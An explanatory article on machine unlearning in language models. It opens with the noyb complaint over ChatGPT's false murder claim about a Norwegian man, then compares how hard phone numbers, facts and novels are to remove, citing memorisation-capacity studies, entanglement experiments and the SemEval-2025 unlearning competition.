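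A second complaint, from noyb (2025), concerns a much more harmful error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, and nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But the answer correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and his number of sons, and it was close on the age gap between two of them. When Holmen contacted OpenAI, he received a standard reply.

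The complaint, filed with the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025, relies on the duty of accuracy. It asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model so it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also requests a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggests a fine.

Unlearning would be a poor remedy for Holmen. There is no sign that any training document contained the murder story, so the developer has no false text to put in the forget set. The model probably generated the story from patterns in other text, such as crime reports. The real details may have come from documents about him, but the complaint doesn't establish this, and some could have been correct by chance. A model retrained without any of the pages that mention him would have less information about him and might still generate a false story when asked.

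Replacement has a different drawback for a private person. To get accurate answers about Holmen, developers would have to train the model on more details of his life. The model could instead reply that it has no reliable information about him. That would be accurate without intruding on his privacy, as long as the model gave the same reply when a user reworded the question.

Web search seems to have stopped ChatGPT from giving the false answer about Holmen. ChatGPT began searching the web after his conversation, and noyb acknowledged in a statement that it no longer described him as a murderer, according to TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint*. But noyb maintained that the false information was still in the system. If ChatGPT invented the story, its weights may never have stored it as a fact, the way they would store a memorised phone number. The fault remains, though,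 if the model can produce the same accusation again without web search, and a correct answer with search switched on can't rule that out.

No authority has yet decided whether a search tool or a block on certain answers satisfies the duty to correct. In the complaint, noyb argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Dublin office had no real power over the model, but the Irish Data Protection Commission has become the lead authority. In late November 2026, noyb still listed the case as pending, with no update since 30 June 2025. Italy acted faster in a separate case and fined OpenAI €15 million for several breaches of the GDPR, but a court in Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

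## Why a phone number is easier to remove than a novel

A phone number is usually easier to remove than a novel because almost nothing in the training data, apart from copies of the number, helps a model produce it, and the model's other answers hardly depend on it. A novel is also thousands of times longer, but this explains less of the difference than one might expect.

The table compares the eight kinds of target. "Inferred" marks entries that no test has measured directly.

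| Target | Size | How exactly someone can name it | Support from other data | Effect of removal on other outputs | How to check removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's record | One row or file | Exactly | Little, unless other sources repeat it | Usually slight (inferred) | Audit the retraining |
| Invented author | 20 questions and answers | Exactly, because the benchmark lists them | Almost none | Worse answers about other invented authors | Compare with a retrained reference |
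| Phone number | 10 digits | Exactly | Copies only | Little general damage with some methods, but a risk to other phone numbers | Prompt for the digits |
| Widely known fact | One sentence | Exactly as a sentence, roughly as a fact | Up to millions of passages, and facts that imply it | Loss of related facts | Try an agreed list of prompts |
| Harry Potter books | Seven novels | Exactly as text, roughly as a story, hardly at all as a style | Copies, quotations, reviews and fan sites | Loss of related knowledge | Test recitation and knowledge of the plot; no good test for style |
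| Song | About 2,000 characters | Exactly as lyrics | Copies, quotations and stock phrases | Less recitation of other works | Measure the probability of each passage |
| Hazardous knowledge | No clear limit | Only by examples | Ordinary science | Worse answers in neighbouring subjects | Set exam questions, then try to retrain the model |
| Wrong data | One label to thousands of examples | Only the part already found | Undiscovered examples of the same error | Should improve | Look for correct answers on affected inputs |

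A phone number's removal is also easier to check than a novel's. A model that has lost the number has a one in ten billion chance of guessing all ten digits, or one in 10,000 if it retains the first six. One correct answer is strong evidence that the number is still in the weights. A novel of 450,000 characters has about 45,000 overlapping passages if a new one starts every ten characters. Testing them all would check only whether the model can reproduce the wording, not whether it can still describe the plot.

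### The sizes in bits

A random digit has ten equally likely values, so a phone number of ten random digits holds 10 × log₂ 10, or about 33 bits. English prose is much easier to predict. If a reader who knows the language needs roughly one bit of information to identify each next character, a novel of 450,000 characters holds about 450,000 bits, as much as 13,500 phone numbers.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much a model can store. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on sequences of random tokens. No general knowledge helps to predict random data, so a model that predicts its training sequences better than chance must have stored something about them. The number of bits memorised is

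N × S × log₂ V − L,

where N is the number of sequences, S is the number of tokens in each (64), V is the size of the vocabulary (2,048), and L is the number of bits needed to write down the data with the trained model's help. Each sequence holds 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the memorised total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing the weights at twice the precision raised the average only to about 3.8.

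At 3.6 bits per weight, the phone number would fill about 9 weights and the novel about 125,000. Even the novel would take up only about 1/560,000 of the capacity of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1.

These figures are averages and don't show which weights an engineer should change. The standard methods failed to identify those weights in tests by Boglioni and colleagues.

The estimate of 3.6 bits is also disputed. An earlier study of invented biographies found about 2 bits per weight when the model saw each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it saw each 100 times. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier experiments understated how much models can hold because training and tuning were limited. They trained tiny models on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times. The width (the length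 of a model's lists of activations) needed to memorise every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

That doesn't mean each weight can hold an unlimited amount. The models also had a table with a separate list of trained numbers for every name, and it grew with the dataset, so much of the information may have been there. The novel is 13,500 times as large as the phone number whatever the capacity estimate. At 2 bits per weight, for example, the phone number would need about 17 weights and the novel about 225,000.

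### Short targets that are hard to remove

The fact that Paris is the capital of France is much harder to remove than a phone number, even though it contains only a quarter as much information. Picking one capital from about 200 takes less than 8 bits. The fact is harder to remove because it appears so often in the training data and so many other facts imply it.

Some phone numbers also appear in many different texts. The title of Tommy Tutone's 1981 song "867-5309/Jenny" contains one, and a model can learn it from lyrics, reviews and jokes about the song. Removing that number would probably be more like removing a line from a famous song than removing a private number, though this is an inference.

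Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change a model, gives a mathematical version of the same point. Triantafillou and colleagues note that in pure differential privacy (δ = 0), a limit of ε for one record becomes kε for k records. Suppose ε is 0.1 and each document counts as one record. Removing one document can then change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. For 100 documents the limit is e^10, or about 22,000, which is practically no limit. A phone number in 100 email signatures would therefore have a much weaker guarantee than a novel that appears in one file.

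### Long texts that leave little behind

An obscure novel may need no removal if the only aim is to stop recitation. Morris and colleagues give the example of a recent model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. If the model divided its capacity evenly among those tokens, a novel of 100,000 tokens would get about 190 bits, enough to store only five phone numbers.

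Models don't divide their capacity evenly. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter book but hardly any of *Sandman Slim*, although it had trained on both.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text, cut into 64-token sequences with all duplicates removed. When the training set was very small, the models could complete every sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the set grew, the success rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate for unseen text. The models' remaining correct completions then came from general knowledge of language. The same may hold for an obscure novel in a commercial model, but this is an inference, because the experiment used short sequences and the novel might be copied or quoted elsewhere in the training data.

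A model may retain traces of a text even if nobody can extract it. In some of these experiments, membership inference (telling whether a sequence was in the training data) scored 0.97 out of 1, even though the models couldn't reproduce any of the sequences. Membership inference became harder as the training set grew, and Morris and colleagues predict that it won't work on a typical passage in today's heavily trained models.

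### Forget sets of the same size

The best evidence that something other than size matters comes from experiments that hold size constant. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Kairan Zhao and colleagues worked with image classifiers and always put 3,000 photos in the forget set. They varied how far the model's activations for the forget set overlapped with those for the retain set, which they call entanglement. Their score is

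(v_R + v_S) / ½(d_R² + d_S²).

Here v_R and v_S are the average squared distances of the retain and forget examples from the centre of their own set, and d_R and d_S are the distances of those two centres from the centre of all the data. Two widely scattered sets with nearly the same centre get a high score. If v_R and v_S are both 4 and d_R and d_S are both 1, the score is 8. If d_R and d_S both increase to 4, the score drops to 0.5.

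The researchers compared the accuracy of the unlearned model with that of the retrained reference model on the forget set, the retain set and new photos. They subtracted each of the three differences from 1 and multiplied the results, so a perfect match scores 1. Every method scored lower when the forget and retain sets were highly entangled. Scores fell most for methods that train the model to give wrong labels, probably because the model also mislabeled similar photos in the retain set.

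This supports the isolation explanation, but a second experiment in the same paper complicates it. Zhao and colleagues compared photos with low, medium and high memorisation scores, again in sets of 3,000. For most methods, the most memorised photos were the hardest to unlearn. By this measure, a phone number that a model can reproduce should be hard to remove. It is about as memorised as training data can be, since a model retrained without it would almost never produce the digits.

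The two findings are compatible because memorisation determines how much the model's answer has to change, and entanglement determines what else changes with it. Removing a phone number requires a large change to a single answer, while removing a famous novel may require large changes to thousands of passages that share words, names and style with other text.

Two further results make the simple rule less reliable. Methods that teach wrong labels did better on highly memorised photos than on barely memorised ones, so the order of difficulty depends on the method. The highly memorised photos, which tend to be unusual, were also no less entangled with the rest of the data. An item can look unusual to a person and still share activations with many others. Boglioni and colleagues had this problem with questions about personal details that all had the same format.

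The paper also suggests a way to handle mixed requests. Zhao and colleagues combined 1,000 photos from each memorisation level into one request. On one dataset, further training on the retain set scored 0.849 when applied to the whole request at once. Leaving the least memorised group alone and treating the others one after another, each with a suitable method, raised the score to 0.965. Splitting the photos at random made the results worse. By analogy, a developer might concentrate on the passages of a novel that a model can recite and leave the rest alone, but the paper did not test text.

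### Random strings and ordinary sentences

In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) came closer to comparing a phone number with prose. They trained a translation model with 220 million weights on about 4.6 million pairs of English and German sentences, plus sets of 512 random strings of ten letters and digits and sets of 512 ordinary sentence pairs. They trained the model on each added set 1, 10 or 100 times. They also trained a reference model without any of the added text.

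They then applied gradient ascent to one set at a time. Removing random strings did little harm to translation. Removing ordinary sentences made translation much worse, even though the reference model translated well without them. But the random strings took more steps to remove. After one pass through the forget set, the model still predicted them better than random strings it had never seen. By then, its predictions of the ordinary sentences had lost all the benefit of training on them and were sometimes worse than the reference model's.

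Baluta and colleagues examined how unlearning affected sentences similar to the ones being removed. The model also forgot similar sentences from its training data, but its predictions for similar sentences outside that data hardly changed. The damage therefore seems to spread mainly to other memorised text. This would fit Jha and colleagues' finding in CleanSlate that models also stopped reciting songs nobody had asked to remove.

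The experiment is limited evidence about phone numbers and novels. The sentences were usually longer than ten characters, so length may explain part of the difference. The experiment used plain gradient ascent, without a retain term to protect other sentences. The random strings were also more isolated than most real phone numbers. Baluta and colleagues avoided a shared opening such as "My secret is:" because lowering the probability of one string might then have lowered the probability of the others. Real numbers often follow "Tel:" or "Call me on", so removing one could affect others.

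### Later work on language models

The choice of examples in a forget set matters even when their number doesn't change. Wang and colleagues tested this on facts about Harry Potter characters, using two forget sets of 236 training examples each. One covered only the target facts, and the other also covered facts that imply them. With NPO and a retain term, covering the supporting facts raised the forgetting score from 0.716 to 0.883 but lowered the share of nearby facts left unchanged from 0.924 to 0.891. Forgetting improved with all five methods tested, but each left fewer nearby facts unchanged.

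Other researchers have looked inside the model for signs that an example will be hard to unlearn. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng and Agarwal, 2026) found that the same procedure reliably erases some examples but not others. The easy ones tend to depend on short pathways in the early and middle layers, and the hard ones on longer pathways that reach the late layers. The paper's difficulty score, based on these patterns, stayed stable across unlearning methods. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) also scores individual examples, based on the hypothesis that hard ones resemble long-term memories. Neither paper shows that phone numbers depend on short pathways and novels on long ones.

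Length also causes problems of its own. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) describes a method that represents each text by the average of its tokens. Short questions and answers averaged 31.5 tokens, and book passages averaged 1,144.7. A key phrase of ten tokens could supply up to 34% of the average for a short text but only 0.9% for a book passage, about the same as any other ten tokens, so the method couldn't single out the important part of a long passage. A method that scores tokens separately would avoid this problem.

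A novel also contains a lot of language that a developer wants the model to keep. *SHRED* (2026) points out that any text to be forgotten mixes a few informative tokens with common phrases that the model also learns from the rest of its training data. Every digit of a random phone number is informative, but a phrase in a novel such as "she opened the door and" may be part of a memorised passage and is also ordinary English.

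### Personal records and stories in the same test

No published experiment appears to have removed both a phone number and a whole novel from one model by the same method. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest equivalent, a competition. The organisers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on invented stories of 150 to 200 words, invented biographies containing details such as phone numbers and home addresses, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Each team's program had to remove about half of the documents of each type and preserve the rest.

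One test gave the model the beginning of a document and compared its continuation with the original. These are the results for the five highest-ranked teams, where 1 is the best score in every column.

| Team and method | Stories removed | Personal records removed | Stories kept | Personal records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA, gradient difference | 0.963 | 0.986 | 0.493 | 0.995 |
| ZJUKLAB, two unlearned models merged | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.671 | 0.952 |
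| YNU, random tokens, then gradient difference | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.896 | 0.981 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus, RMU | 0.594 | 0.994 | 0.485 | 0.290 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei, new loss function | 0.587 | 0.634 | 0.502 | 0.392 |

The top three teams removed the targeted personal records and stories almost completely. Of the text they were meant to keep, their models could still complete nearly all the personal records but lost between a tenth and a half of the stories. Ramakrishna and colleagues consider the personal records the easier task because most of the answers are short facts.

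The other two teams' results don't fit that pattern. RMU removed the chosen records but also destroyed most of the records it was supposed to keep, and it damaged those records more than the stories. This would be expected if the records' shared format gave them similar activations, but the competition didn't test that explanation.

The organisers had tried four standard methods themselves, as Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in *LUME*. All four badly damaged the model's knowledge of the documents it was meant to keep, and three reduced its scores to zero at some point during the run. Results varied between the three types of document, which the organisers took as a sign that some types were harder to unlearn than others.

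The competition is weak evidence about novels. At one bit per character, a story of this length holds about 1,000 bits, roughly 1/450 as much as the novel. The stories were also new, so the web had no copies, reviews or quotations of them, which are probably the biggest obstacle to removing a famous book. The personal records were short biographies that included phone numbers among other details, and the published scores don't separate the two. The benchmark in *FIT to Forget* (2026) combines personal information, copyrighted text and harmful content, but its documents are mostly short too, and the most common lengths are under 100 tokens.

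Researchers could test this directly by training one model on random phone numbers and an unpublished novel, varying how many copies and quotations of each the training data contains. Comparing the model after unlearning with one retrained without that data would show how much of the difficulty comes from length and how much from the surrounding text.
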